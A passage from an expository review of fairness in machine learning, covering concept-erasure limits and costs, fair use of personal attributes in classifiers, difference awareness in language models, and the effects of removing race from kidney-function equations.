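Stopping the removal early is not a safe remedy, because the classifier can by then rely more on S than it did at the start. In an artificial text task with an agreement rate of 80%, Kumar and colleagues found that when main-task accuracy began to drop, changing S shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the removal started. In their tests, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words without eliminating it, and made no significant difference on the tweets. Adversarial training also increased reliance on negation in a classifier that had barely used negation before.

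These failures also affect tests that use a drop in accuracy after removal to infer that a classifier relied on S. A large drop may mean that the classifier used S, or that the method destroyed C. A small drop is easier to interpret, if the method did remove S. Kim and colleagues' finding that linearly removing sex hardly affected diagnosis is therefore more secure than Joshi and colleagues' finding that removing word overlap badly hurt performance.

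Kumar and colleagues studied only two methods, but they conjecture that other probe-based methods will fail in the same way. HSIC methods avoid this weakness because they do not use a trained probe to locate S, but they still have to remove any part of C that predicts S.

### The limits of perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows that perfect erasure can keep at most H(R|S) bits of information, and that a method keeping a larger amount, u bits, must leak at least u − H(R|S) bits about S. For example, if R has eight equally common values, four for each of two values of S, it contains 3 bits and perfect erasure can keep at most 2. A method that keeps 2.5 bits must leak at least half a bit about S.

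In this example, a method can reach the limit by pairing each value in group A with one in group B and giving both the same new value. Suppose three of A's values have label 1 but only one of B's does. The table shows two ways to pair them.

| | Labels in a careful pairing, A and B | Labels in a careless pairing, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Pair 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
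| Pair 3 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Pair 4 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Best possible accuracy | 75% | 50% |

Both pairings erase S perfectly and keep 2 bits, but only the careful one helps predict the label. Its 75% accuracy is the highest the base rates allow. A developer who knows the task should therefore use the task's labels during erasure where possible, and judge the result by task accuracy, not total information kept.

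The theory guarantees that perfect erasure is possible when the number of possible representations is finite and the representations of different groups don't overlap, but a method may still fall short of the theoretical limit. In the paper's controlled tests, existing methods either left significant information about S or lost all the useful information.

### Measured costs of nonlinear erasure

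Akbari and colleagues measured task accuracy at each stage of erasure, whereas earlier papers had mostly reported it only at the end. Older methods fell well short of full erasure. On three text datasets, a probe still scored 8 to 14 points above chance after the best of these methods had been applied.

The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the correlation in the data. In one test, the task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and S was race, inferred from dialect. The representations came from DeepMoji, a network trained on emoji. The table gives sentiment accuracy as Obliviator made race harder to recover. The agreement rate here is the share of happy tweets written in African American English and of sad tweets written in Standard American English.

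| Accuracy of the race probe | ρ = 50% | ρ = 60% | ρ = 70% | ρ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Near-complete erasure lowered task accuracy by less than one point on balanced data and by nearly 15 points when the agreement rate was 80%. At the 80% rate, task accuracy also fell faster in the later stages of erasure. It dropped two points as the probe's accuracy was brought down to 75%, then about six more for each further ten-point reduction in the probe's accuracy.

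Simai and colleagues reported comparable measurements for four language models. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies in which the label is one of 28 professions and S is gender. Always guessing the more common gender would be correct 53.7% of the time. Obliviator's range covers its versions with and without task labels.

| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy before | After, autoencoder | After, Obliviator |
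|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 80.5% | 74% | 56% to 61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | not reported | 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 84.8% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 63% | 83.4% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

Hiding gender with the autoencoder lowered task accuracy by 2 to 9 points in the three models with a baseline. LLaMA lost the least accuracy, but its erasure was also the least complete. On BERT representations of tweets, a four-layer probe recovered race 52.9% of the time in one dataset (chance was 50.1%) and 64.1% in another (chance was 63.1%). Task accuracy on these tweets was 69.1% for detecting mentions of other users and 67.2% for sentiment.

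The Obliviator figures in this table come from runs by researchers with a competing method. Akbari and colleagues describe only mild damage for DeepSeek when Obliviator has task labels, which is hard to reconcile with the table's fall from 84.8% to at most 70%. Simai and colleagues report the best of five runs for each method, whereas Akbari and colleagues report their worst curve. The autoencoder's lead looks too large for this difference in reporting to explain, but an independent comparison would settle the question.

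Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduced accuracy less in LLaMA and DeepSeek than in BERT, and concluded that the loss depends partly on how a model arranges its information. The correlation between gender and profession is the same for every model, so it can't explain these differences between models.

To isolate the effect of that correlation, Simai and colleagues built artificial data in which they could vary the overlap between S and the useful information. Each case had three independent useful numbers. They calculated a score from the first,

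score = α × (first number) + √(1 − α²) × noise

and set S to the quarter of the range of scores into which it fell. At α = 0, S has nothing to do with the useful numbers. At α = 1, S is the first number's quartile, so complete erasure has to give up 2 bits about that number.

A probe could not recover S after erasure at any α. The second and third numbers stayed almost perfectly recoverable throughout, while the first became gradually harder to recover as α increased, with most of it surviving up to α = 0.5. The decoder also rebuilt each case with a different value of S, and the result was compared with the correct answer. The mean squared error rose from 0.011 at α = 0 to 0.056 at α = 0.5 and 0.206 at α = 1. A good method should behave this way, losing only what overlaps with S. But in this data the overlap was confined to one clearly separate number, which is rarely the case in real representations.

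Simai and colleagues also found such overlap in real text. They sorted prompts for a language model into 20 topics, and the topic alone predicted whether a prompt was toxic 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Any method that keeps the topic therefore leaves toxicity at least that predictable.

### Losses that an average hides

Removing gender information can matter only for inputs that involve gender, and a standard test set may contain few of them. Kaneko and colleagues therefore compared BERT's performance loss on all examples from the nine language tasks in GLUE, a widely used benchmark, with its loss on examples containing female words, male words or occupation names. The table shows the changes in points on four of the tasks for gender swapping and for a method that removes gender directions from BERT's representations.

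| Task | Swapping, all | Female words | Occupations | Projection, all | Female words | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | −0.11 | −0.81 | −0.25 | +0.22 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | −0.21 | −0.69 | −0.25 | +0.14 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Inference (MNLI) | −0.55 | −0.90 | −0.63 | −0.05 | −0.47 | −0.32 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | −1.36 | −3.42 | −1.45 | −0.32 | −0.86 | −0.55 |

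Projection seems to improve BERT overall on sentiment and duplicate questions, but not on the examples with female words. The result for female words was worse than the overall result in all 27 comparisons, across nine tasks and three methods.

That consistency is better evidence than any single row. Only 187 of the 872 SST-2 sentences contain female words, so a loss of 0.81 points is about one and a half sentences. The duplicate-question task has 7,415 examples with female words, so a loss of 0.69 points is about 51 examples. The group with male words is less informative because it includes 79% of the SST-2 sentences, so its average can't differ much from the overall one. The group may be this large because the search matched "he" inside words such as "the".

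Kaneko and colleagues then swapped gender in a growing share of the training data. On the three largest tasks, the losses for gendered and occupational examples grew as that share increased. On two of the three, the overall loss showed no clear trend, so a developer who checked only the average could have missed the growing losses on those examples.

Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, also used gender swapping and reached a more favourable conclusion. They continued BERT's general training on swapped text and reduced their measure of bias between "he" and "she" from 1.27 to 0.08, with no loss of performance on later tasks. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Kaneko and colleagues swapped words while training BERT for each task, which may do more harm than swapping them beforehand. But Kaneko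 and colleagues' overall change on SST-2 was also negligible, at about one sentence in 872. Average performance can therefore stay the same even if performance on the examples that matter gets worse, and only results for those examples could rule this out.

### Levelling down

A removal method can make groups more equal by making one of them worse off and helping nobody, which is called levelling down. In the table of sick and healthy people, flagging 20 people in each group does this. It makes the flagging rates equal, but compared with the perfect rule, it misses 40 sick people in group A and finds no additional sick people in group B.

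Whether a lower rate makes a group worse off depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. If they are treated, a sick person who isn't flagged is harmed. If they are detained, those who aren't flagged may benefit, and the harm falls on others.

Fairness scores alone can't reveal levelling down. In the tweet experiment at an agreement rate of 80%, Obliviator cut the difference between the two dialects' rates of positive predictions from 0.375 to 0.067, but sentiment accuracy fell by nearly 15 points, so at least one group lost that much. In some cases, erasure lowered accuracy for both groups in Jones and colleagues' medical networks.

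The last stage of erasure can reduce accuracy without making predictions fairer. At the same agreement rate, lowering the race probe's accuracy from 65% to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy from 64.1% to 57.8%. The difference in positive predictions between racial groups rose from 0.020 to 0.067, and the difference in true positive rates stayed at about 0.09. If the goal is fair predictions rather than hiding race, a developer should stop erasing when fairness stops improving. Methods that keep S may avoid some of the loss.

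### Checks after removal

The following checks test separately whether S is gone, whether the classifier still uses it, and what else the method removed. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish these three things.

1. Apply the method to a classifier that does not use S, as Kumar and colleagues did. To get one, train it on cases that all have the same value of S. If removal lowers its accuracy, the method is destroying core features. If its predictions start to change with S, the method is adding the problem it should solve.

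2. Try to recover S with several kinds of probe, train each more than once, and report the highest accuracy. In one of Akbari and colleagues' trials, neural probes did no better than chance while a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, was right about 80% of the time. For overall independence, compare the result with always guessing the most common value of S. For independence within each class, run the probes on one class at a time.

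3. Test independence directly if S has to stay hidden. Calculate HSIC on new cases, shuffle the values of S many times, and see whether the real figure stands out from the shuffled ones. Simai and colleagues ran this test on their erased representations of tweets. It detected no dependence in any of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, but with 5,000 tweets it did so in 13 of 20 samples for one dataset and 10 of 20 for the other. The test should therefore use as many cases as an adversary could collect.

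4. Test reliance separately, since S can be present in R without affecting predictions. Kumar and colleagues' spuriousness score compares accuracy on conflicting cases with that of a classifier trained without the correlation:

   score = |1 − (accuracy on conflicting cases) / (accuracy of the clean classifier on them)|

A classifier with 60% accuracy where the clean one has 80% gets a score of 0.25. A classifier that does better than the clean one on these cases also gets a positive score, so the two accuracies are needed to tell which did better.

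5. Measure task accuracy on the inputs that involve S, such as sentences with gendered words, and give the number of examples. If there are only a few hundred, collect more before treating a difference of less than a point as either a loss or a reassurance.

6. List each group's accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate before and after removal, on cases that resemble deployment. If a gap closed only because the better-off group got worse, try a milder setting or independence within each class, and compare the groups again.

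## Keeping the feature and using it fairly

A developer who is worried about S can keep it and limit how it affects predictions. Researchers call two versions of this policy "fair use." Nahon and colleagues use the term for balancing S with the other features to make the classifier more accurate. This can raise average accuracy while making predictions worse for one group. The formal version, which applies when S is a personal attribute such as age or sex, requires that using the attribute not make predictions worse for any group.

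### Two conditions for using a personal attribute

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, proposed the conditions with medicine in mind, where doctors often record such attributes and should do their best for each patient without harming any. Let h₀ be a generic classifier trained without the attribute. Let h_g be the predictions that a classifier with the attribute gives to people who report that they belong to group g. For every group g and every other group g′,

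error_g(h_g) ≤ error_g(h₀)

error_g(h_g) ≤ error_g(h_g′)

Here error_g is the error rate among members of group g. The first condition, rationality, means predictions for the group are at least as accurate as they would be without the attribute. The second, envy-freeness, means members of the group would not get more accurate predictions by claiming to belong to another group.

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, named these conditions after fair use, the copyright rule that lets people use a protected work without the owner's permission. If both conditions hold, anyone who wants an accurate prediction does best, on average, by reporting their group truthfully. If either fails, some group would do better by misreporting its membership or withholding it. Suriyakumar et al. treat the conditions as a minimum, since people may have other reasons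 to keep an attribute private.

The conditions protect each group as a whole but not every person in it. Suppose the generic classifier gets 20 of a group's 100 members wrong and the new one gets 15 wrong. The group has fewer errors, but 10 of those 15 may be people the generic classifier got right.

Using the feature fairly also differs from making the classifier equally accurate for each group. In an example from Ustun and colleagues with two groups of about 600 people, inputs that usually have positive labels in group A usually have negative labels in group B. Group A is slightly larger, so a classifier that isn't given group membership learns A's pattern.

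| | Error in group A | Error in group B |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier without the attribute | 33% | 67% |
| One classifier, required to be equally accurate | 50% | 50% |
| A separate classifier for each group | 33% | 33% |

Requiring equal accuracy from a single classifier helps B at A's expense. Separate classifiers help B and leave A as it was.

### How average accuracy can rise while one group loses

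Adding an attribute to a classifier does not guarantee that the classifier will use it fairly. Suriyakumar and colleagues show this with 101 people in four groups. A generic classifier labels everyone negative. A second classifier adds one number to a person's score if they are young and another if they are female.

| Group | People | True label | Errors without age and sex | Errors with age and sex |
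|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | Negative | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | Positive | 25 | 0 |
| Old women | 25 | Positive | 25 | 0 |
| Old men | 27 | Negative | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | | 50 | 24 |

Using age and sex raises average accuracy from about 50% to 76%, but lowers accuracy for young women from 100% to zero. To label young men correctly, the classifier has to add enough to the score for youth to make it positive, and to label old women correctly, it has to do the same for being female. A young woman gets both additions, so the classifier wrongly labels her positive. She would get the right label if she claimed to be an old man, so the classifier fails both conditions. Removing age and sex would fix this but result in 50 errors, while adding a term for being both young and female would fix it with no errors.

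The same pattern appears in real data. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a classifier to detect sleep apnea, a breathing disorder, in 1,152 patients. Adding age and sex lowered the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%. For women under 30, the error fell from 38.1% to 26.8%. But it rose by 2.8 points for men under 30 and by 2.6 points for women over 60. These two groups are small, so the increases amount to about one extra error among the men and three among the women.

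To see how common such losses are, they tested classifiers on unseen patients from six clinical datasets. They grouped patients by age and sex, or by age and HIV status in one dataset. They report that logistic regression, a standard method for clinical predictions, produced a significant violation in error rate for at least one group on four of the six datasets, though their results table lists violations on five. When they measured AUROC or the reliability of predicted probabilities instead, they found violations on five.

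The count is uncertain because the tests used a lenient 10% significance level and some groups were tiny. The smallest dataset had 181 patients, and holding out a fifth of them for testing left about nine test patients per group. But the attributes did little for the average patient either. Adding them changed the overall test error by anything from a 1.3-point increase to a 0.3-point decrease. Developers who collect a sensitive attribute to improve predictions should therefore check that it does.

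### Methods that use group membership

The simplest method gives each group its own threshold, the score above which the classifier predicts "positive". Adding the group as an input to a linear classifier has the same effect. Separate thresholds work when the groups differ by a constant shift, as in the earlier blood-test example, where thresholds of 0.5 for one group and 1.5 for the other classify everyone correctly.

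Separate thresholds aren't enough when a feature has opposite meanings in two groups. Ustun and colleagues describe two equally large groups where a feature value of 1 means "positive" in one and "negative" in the other. A linear classifier with shared weights and separate thresholds misclassifies a quarter of people, but using a separate classifier for each group produces no errors.

In *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) developed a way to train a separate classifier for each group on top of any learning algorithm. The main drawback is that each classifier has less training data. They use transfer learning to reduce this problem, so that a small group's classifier also learns from the other groups' data. Ustun and colleagues point out that some groups still lost accuracy in those experiments.

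Suriyakumar and colleagues found that separate logistic regressions lowered overall test error on five of their six datasets, by up to 7.0 points, but raised one group's error by 23 points on the dataset with groups defined by HIV status and age. They suggest giving each group the predictions of whichever available classifier is most accurate for it. The developer has to confirm the choice on fresh data, because the best score in a small group may be due to luck.

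Ustun and colleagues instead decide which groups need their own classifier. Their method starts with one classifier for everyone, then repeatedly splits a group by an attribute such as age and trains new classifiers on the parts. At each step it chooses the split least likely to violate the two conditions. It then tests the set of classifiers from every stage on held-out data, discards any set that significantly violates a condition, and picks the remaining set with the lowest error in its worst-off group.

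They tried this on five datasets, covering income, two kinds of reoffending, sleep apnea and lung cancer. The method produced no significant violations on the test data, whereas training a separate logistic regression for every group produced violations on three datasets. The group that benefited most gained between 2.2 and 30.8 points of accuracy, depending on the dataset. The largest gain was on the sleep apnea dataset, where two classifiers served six groups. The accuracy gap between the best-off and worst-off groups shrank on three datasets and grew on two, which fair use allows.

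Failing to find a violation does not prove that there is none. Their test assumes that the conditions hold until the data show otherwise, so it can miss losses in small groups. In their theory, the number of people needed to guarantee a gain grows with the inverse square of the gain's size, so guaranteeing a one-point gain takes about 100 times as many people as guaranteeing a ten-point gain.

Multitask learning is a compromise between training one classifier for all groups and training a separate one for each. It trains a shared model together with a model for each group, so small groups benefit from what all groups have in common. In neural networks, developers often give each group its own output layer, or head, on top of a shared representation.

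All these methods need S at prediction time, which the law may forbid. Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2018), in *Taking Advantage of Multitask Learning for Fair Classification*, therefore replace S with a guess, Ŝ, based only on the other inputs, C. During training, they use the real S to learn the group models, with a constraint that keeps error rates similar across groups. At prediction time they use f(C, Ŝ), so two people with the same C get the same prediction whatever their groups. When C is a weak predictor of the group, the choice between the group models is close to random.

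On the Adult income data and the COMPAS records, they report that this matched the accuracy of the best model that used the real attribute and further improved fairness. The guess adds no information because it comes from inputs the classifier already has, so any gain comes from making better use of those inputs. In the running example, S helps only when C reveals nothing, and in those cases a guess at S would be no better than chance. The policy would therefore score 90%, the same as removing S, instead of the 98% that comes from falling back on the real S. Like robust self-training, it also relies on proxies for the attribute, so it does not satisfy someone who objects to any influence of group membership.

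### Adapting a spurious feature to a new place

When S is the background of a photograph or the habits of a particular hospital, using it wrongs nobody, and the main danger is that its link to the label will change. A developer who has labelled cases from the new setting can relearn the link, and one who doesn't can use Stable Feature Boosting, the adaptive method from *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*.

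The method first trains on data from several places and looks for features whose relationship to the label is the same in all of them. In the new place, a classifier based on those features gives each case a provisional label, Ŷ. A second classifier learns to predict Ŷ from S. Because some provisional labels are wrong, the method then corrects the second classifier's predictions:

P(Y=1|S) = [P(Ŷ=1|S) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

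Here ε₀ and ε₁ are the shares of true 0s and true 1s whose provisional labels are correct. The method estimates them from the stable classifier's probabilities, so those probabilities must be accurate.

The synthetic data described earlier illustrate the correction. In these data, the stable feature is right 75% of the time and S agrees with the label 10% of the time. The method uses probabilities, but the arithmetic is simpler if the provisional label is whatever the stable feature indicates. When S points to class 1, the true label is 1 in 10% of cases, and the provisional label is 1 in 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30% of cases. The correction turns this 30% into (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 10%, which is the true figure, and it uses no true labels from the new place.

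The last step combines the two predictions by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the base rate. If the stable feature favours class 1 by 3 to 1 and S now counts against class 1 by 9 to 1, the combined odds are 3 to 1 against class 1. Using S this way gives at most 90% accuracy, and the method nearly reached that.

The theory requires the stable features to be at least slightly predictive of the label in the new place. The weaker they are, the more unlabelled cases the method needs. The stable features and S must also be independent given the label, because otherwise the errors in the provisional labels vary with S and the correction is no longer accurate. In a second synthetic dataset that violated this condition, adaptation still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. The paper suggests that the violation was mild in the test data, or that a weaker condition is enough.

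The gains on real images were smaller. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects, adapting to an unseen style raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 points. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all the methods performed similarly after proper tuning. The hardest part in practice is finding stable features.

In the running example, where the independence condition holds, adaptive use would ideally match or beat both removal and the fixed fallback policy at every agreement rate. But the developer has to collect unlabelled cases from each new place and update the classifier again if the link changes.

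### Difference awareness in language models

Developers usually try to make a language model ignore group membership by telling it to be unbiased. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can still recognise groups when the difference matters. They built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. For half the questions in each set, the right answer picks one of two groups, and for the other half it treats both the same.

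Four of the sets are about facts. In one question, a clothing shop bans headwear, and the model must choose which item the shop could forbid an employee to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religion, so the answer is the cap. The other four sets depend on values, as Wang and colleagues state openly. One is based on the view that employers should make extra efforts to recruit groups underrepresented in well-paid jobs. A model whose answers conflict with that view will score badly, however accurate it is about the facts.

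They used two scores. DiffAware is the share of the questions with a relevant difference on which the model picks the right group. CtxtAware shows whether it makes distinctions only where it should:

CtxtAware = (correct distinctions) / (correct distinctions + distinctions where the groups should be treated alike)

Both scores are needed because a model that picked a group for every question, and the right group whenever there was one, would score 100% on DiffAware but 50% on CtxtAware.

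Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 95% on established fairness tests but rarely more than 75% on these. The established tests could not reveal the problem because 32 of the 37 that Wang and colleagues reviewed reward treating groups identically. More capable models tended to score higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

They then gave three of the larger models four debiasing prompts from earlier research. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, most sharply on the questions about values. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could claim asylum. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model prompted to be less biased may grant asylum to one group instead of refusing both. Some models also reversed correct factual answers. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an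 occupation would deny it when told to be fair.

One of the four prompts said it was illegal to consider protected characteristics and told the model to answer as if it had not seen them. A lower score after that prompt shows that the model followed the instruction, not that it had lost the ability to recognise the difference.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the four value-based sets with ten models, most of them newer. They asked each question, then asked it again with one of two debiasing instructions or with no instruction. The table shows DiffAware for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. Guessing would score 33%.

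| Questions about | First answer | Question repeated | After the two debiasing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% and 0.0% |
| Offensive statements | 27.1% | 18.6% | 8.9% and 8.4% |
| Affirmative action | 76.8% | 63.1% | 4.8% and 6.4% |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8% | 28.0% | 2.1% and 4.7% |

The paper's results tables are inconsistent about which scores belong to the repeated question. The assignment used above is more plausible because under it, several models' answers hardly change when the question is simply repeated. Zhang and colleagues average all three follow-ups, which gives 24.8% for affirmative action and understates the effect of the debiasing instructions. By their averages, DiffAware fell in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and question set and rose in the other seven. The largest rise was from 13.1% to 49.5%, for GLM-5.1 on offensive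 statements.

The effect of debiasing on overall accuracy depended on the mix of questions, as it does in classifiers. On affirmative action, DiffAware fell for all ten models, but overall accuracy rose for seven. Those seven had often favoured one group where neither needed help, and debiasing corrected enough of these errors to outweigh the ones it caused. If the difference between groups had mattered in a larger share of the questions, the same change would have lowered accuracy.

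Zhang and colleagues argue that the models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They asked the models to decide whether group membership was relevant before answering. In 28 of the 40 combinations, this gave the highest DiffAware score of the five approaches compared. On affirmative action, GPT-5.6-Luna's score rose from 76.8% to 89.7%.

That only partly supports their view, because the model's overall accuracy on those questions fell from 60.4% to 51.9%. It classified group membership as relevant in 96.7% of them, although it was relevant in only half. Given the correct answer to the first step, the model scored 85.9% overall, though that hint also reveals much of the final answer. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off with prompts that encouraged models to notice differences. A prompt can make a model more likely to distinguish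 groups, but models are still poor at identifying when they should.

Training may work better than prompting. *DART* (2026) reports that training a small model on a stronger model's answers, then repairing harmful explanations, raised accuracy on this kind of question from 39.0% to 68.8%. The repair was needed because learning to distinguish groups had made some of the model's explanations more harmful. The measurements of harm are uncertain because they come from automatic tools that were not designed for answers that have to mention demographic groups.

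### The case for removing a protected attribute

The most practical objection to fair use is that it needs personal data. People may not want to disclose their race or HIV status, and a leak could harm them. Defenders reply that checking a classifier for unequal errors requires the same data even after the attribute is removed, but a check needs it only for a sample of people, whereas a classifier that uses the attribute needs it for everyone. A better reply is to let people decline and receive the generic prediction. Developers can also stop asking for an attribute that brings no measurable gain, as Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) pursues the two fair-use guarantees without access to the attribute. People then don't have to disclose it, but a method that groups them by their other features may still reveal something they preferred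 to keep private.

A second objection is that using an attribute can entrench a temporary link between it and the outcome. If a lender refuses one group more often because its members once defaulted more, it collects less evidence that their default rate has fallen. Suriyakumar and colleagues add that race in a clinical model can act as a "smoke screen" by making differences in health look like the result of an unchangeable trait, which discourages people from tackling their social causes.

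Defenders can answer that a developer should repeat the tests regularly and drop the attribute when it stops helping. This works if the new labels are reliable. If doctors miss many cases in one group, a classifier can meet both conditions by learning to miss them too. Removing the attribute does not guarantee better diagnoses, because the faulty labels remain and other features may reveal the group. But without an outside check on the labels, developers have more reason to be cautious about an attribute that could lead the classifier to underdiagnose a group because doctors neglected it in the past.

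The deepest objection is that a person should not get a different decision because of the group they belong to. Wang and colleagues, who favour difference awareness, accept that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination and presents group differences as rigid and legitimate. The usual reply is that every classifier, with or without the attribute, judges people by what has been true of others like them. Without the attribute, it may judge a minority by the majority's pattern, as it did with groups A and B. This reply is good where everyone wants an accurate answer, as most patients do, but weaker where people want a particular outcome. If a classifier rejects a job applicant because of their sex, the applicant gains nothing from knowing that it is more accurate for their sex as a whole. Ustun and colleagues themselves consider equal treatment or equal outcomes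 the better standard for hiring and sentencing.

Guaranteeing fairness to individuals instead of groups does not solve this problem. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) requires that no one prefer another person's chances to their own, given how much they value each outcome. This can work when people want different things, such as different advertisements. But if every applicant wants the loan, all of them must have the same chance of getting it, whether or not they can repay. A lender that gives applicants different chances therefore needs another standard for deciding whether group membership may count.

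## Race, sex and age in medical and public decisions

Hospitals and public agencies have removed attributes such as race from some of their formulas and models. People act on the predictions these produce, so removing an attribute can change who gets an organ, a scan or a disability payment even when it barely changes accuracy.

AUROC can miss such changes because it only measures how well a model ranks people. Decisions usually depend on whether a predicted value crosses a cut-off, so the model also has to be well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match the observed rates. For example, about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk should fall ill. A model can rank patients well and still underestimate the risk for everyone in one group.

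### Race in kidney-function equations

Doctors judge kidney function by how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring this takes hours, so doctors usually estimate it with equations that use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. People with more muscle have more creatinine at the same kidney function, so the equations also use age and sex. The standard US equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants with the same measured kidney function.

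Laboratories could remove race by dropping the multiplier without refitting the equation, or by switching to a 2021 equation refitted without race. The table gives the median errors, in millilitres per minute adjusted for body size, for 4,050 people whose kidney function was also measured directly. Of these, 579 were Black.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients | Difference between groups |
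|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Refitting raised everyone's estimates, which halved the error that dropping the multiplier caused for Black patients but left the difference between the groups the same. These effects barely show up in a common measure of accuracy, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value. That share was at least 85% in both groups with all three equations.

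The errors also vary between countries. Lahens, Vidal-Petiot and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical factors associated with biased estimation of glomerular filtration rate*, compared estimates with measured kidney function in 3,838 patients in Paris. Estimates from the 2009 equation were typically 10% too high and differed by only 2% between patients of sub-Saharan African origin and otherwise similar patients. Estimates from the race-free 2021 equation were typically 12% too high, but about 12% lower for patients of African origin than for otherwise similar patients. This suggests that the 2021 equation was roughly right for patients of African origin and too high for the others.

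*Histological and clinical phenotypes of diabetic kidney disease* reports that, in a British group of patients with the disease, the 2021 equation's estimates were 7.6 units too low for Black patients and 7.5 too high for South Asian patients. The American equations had only distinguished Black patients from everyone else, so restoring the old multiplier would not help South Asian patients. An estimate that is too high may delay their treatment.

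A better measurement can reduce the need to use race in estimating kidney function. Cystatin C, a protein in the blood, depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, pooled results from several studies and found that equations using cystatin C without race or creatinine were on average 0.5 units too high for Black patients and 0.1 too low for others. Neither error was distinguishable from zero. But in Paris, cystatin C equations gave higher estimates for patients of sub-Saharan African origin than for otherwise similar patients. HIV infection and steroid treatment also distorted the estimates.

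### Who gained and lost from the new kidney estimates

A lower estimate of kidney function makes a patient appear sicker. *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* found that, in US survey data from 2017 and 2018, switching to the 2021 equation raised the share of Black adults with low estimated kidney function from 6.8% to 9.7% and lowered the share of White adults from 8.5% to 6.4%.

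Removing the race multiplier from estimates of kidney function helps Black patients who need transplants. In the US, patients can start to build up waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or when they start dialysis. If a Black patient's creatinine would have given anyone else an estimate of 18, the multiplier raised it to 20.9, so the patient did not yet qualify.

Removing the multiplier did not restore the waiting time these patients had already lost. A separate policy from January 2023 therefore backdated their waiting times (UNOS, *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*). Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy's effects in 181,314 transplant candidates. According to HealthDay, 21,119 candidates received a correction by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years, and the policy was associated with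 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the increase came right after the policy change and then levelled off.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in transplantation may have contributed. It also measures the benefit of compensating people for an old equation, not the benefit of using a new one. On the latter, OPTN (2024), the US transplant network, reported that Black candidates' chances of getting onto the waiting list and qualifying for waiting time had improved two years after it adopted race-neutral estimates.

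Compensation also depends on old records. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 274 Black patients at one transplant centre were eligible for a correction, but only 109 received one. The centre lacked the necessary laboratory records for 104 of the others.

A lower estimate of kidney function can mean a smaller dose of chemotherapy or exclusion from a trial. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes simulations by Casal and colleagues, who used records from 340 Black patients in early cancer trials and the dosing rules for ten drugs. When they dropped the multiplier, the number of patients who would be ineligible or have their dose adjusted rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. Whether this would harm them depends on their true kidney function, because a full dose could have been toxic if the old estimate was too high.

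Other decisions barely changed. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* found minimal effects on decisions about diabetes drugs among 300 Black patients. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the equations in 21,617 adults from six ethnic groups in Amsterdam and found almost no change in who counted as having kidney disease, probably because most adults in a general population are far from the cut-off. The same change in an estimate matters much more in a clinic where many patients are close to the cut-off.

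### Lung function: similar accuracy, different decisions

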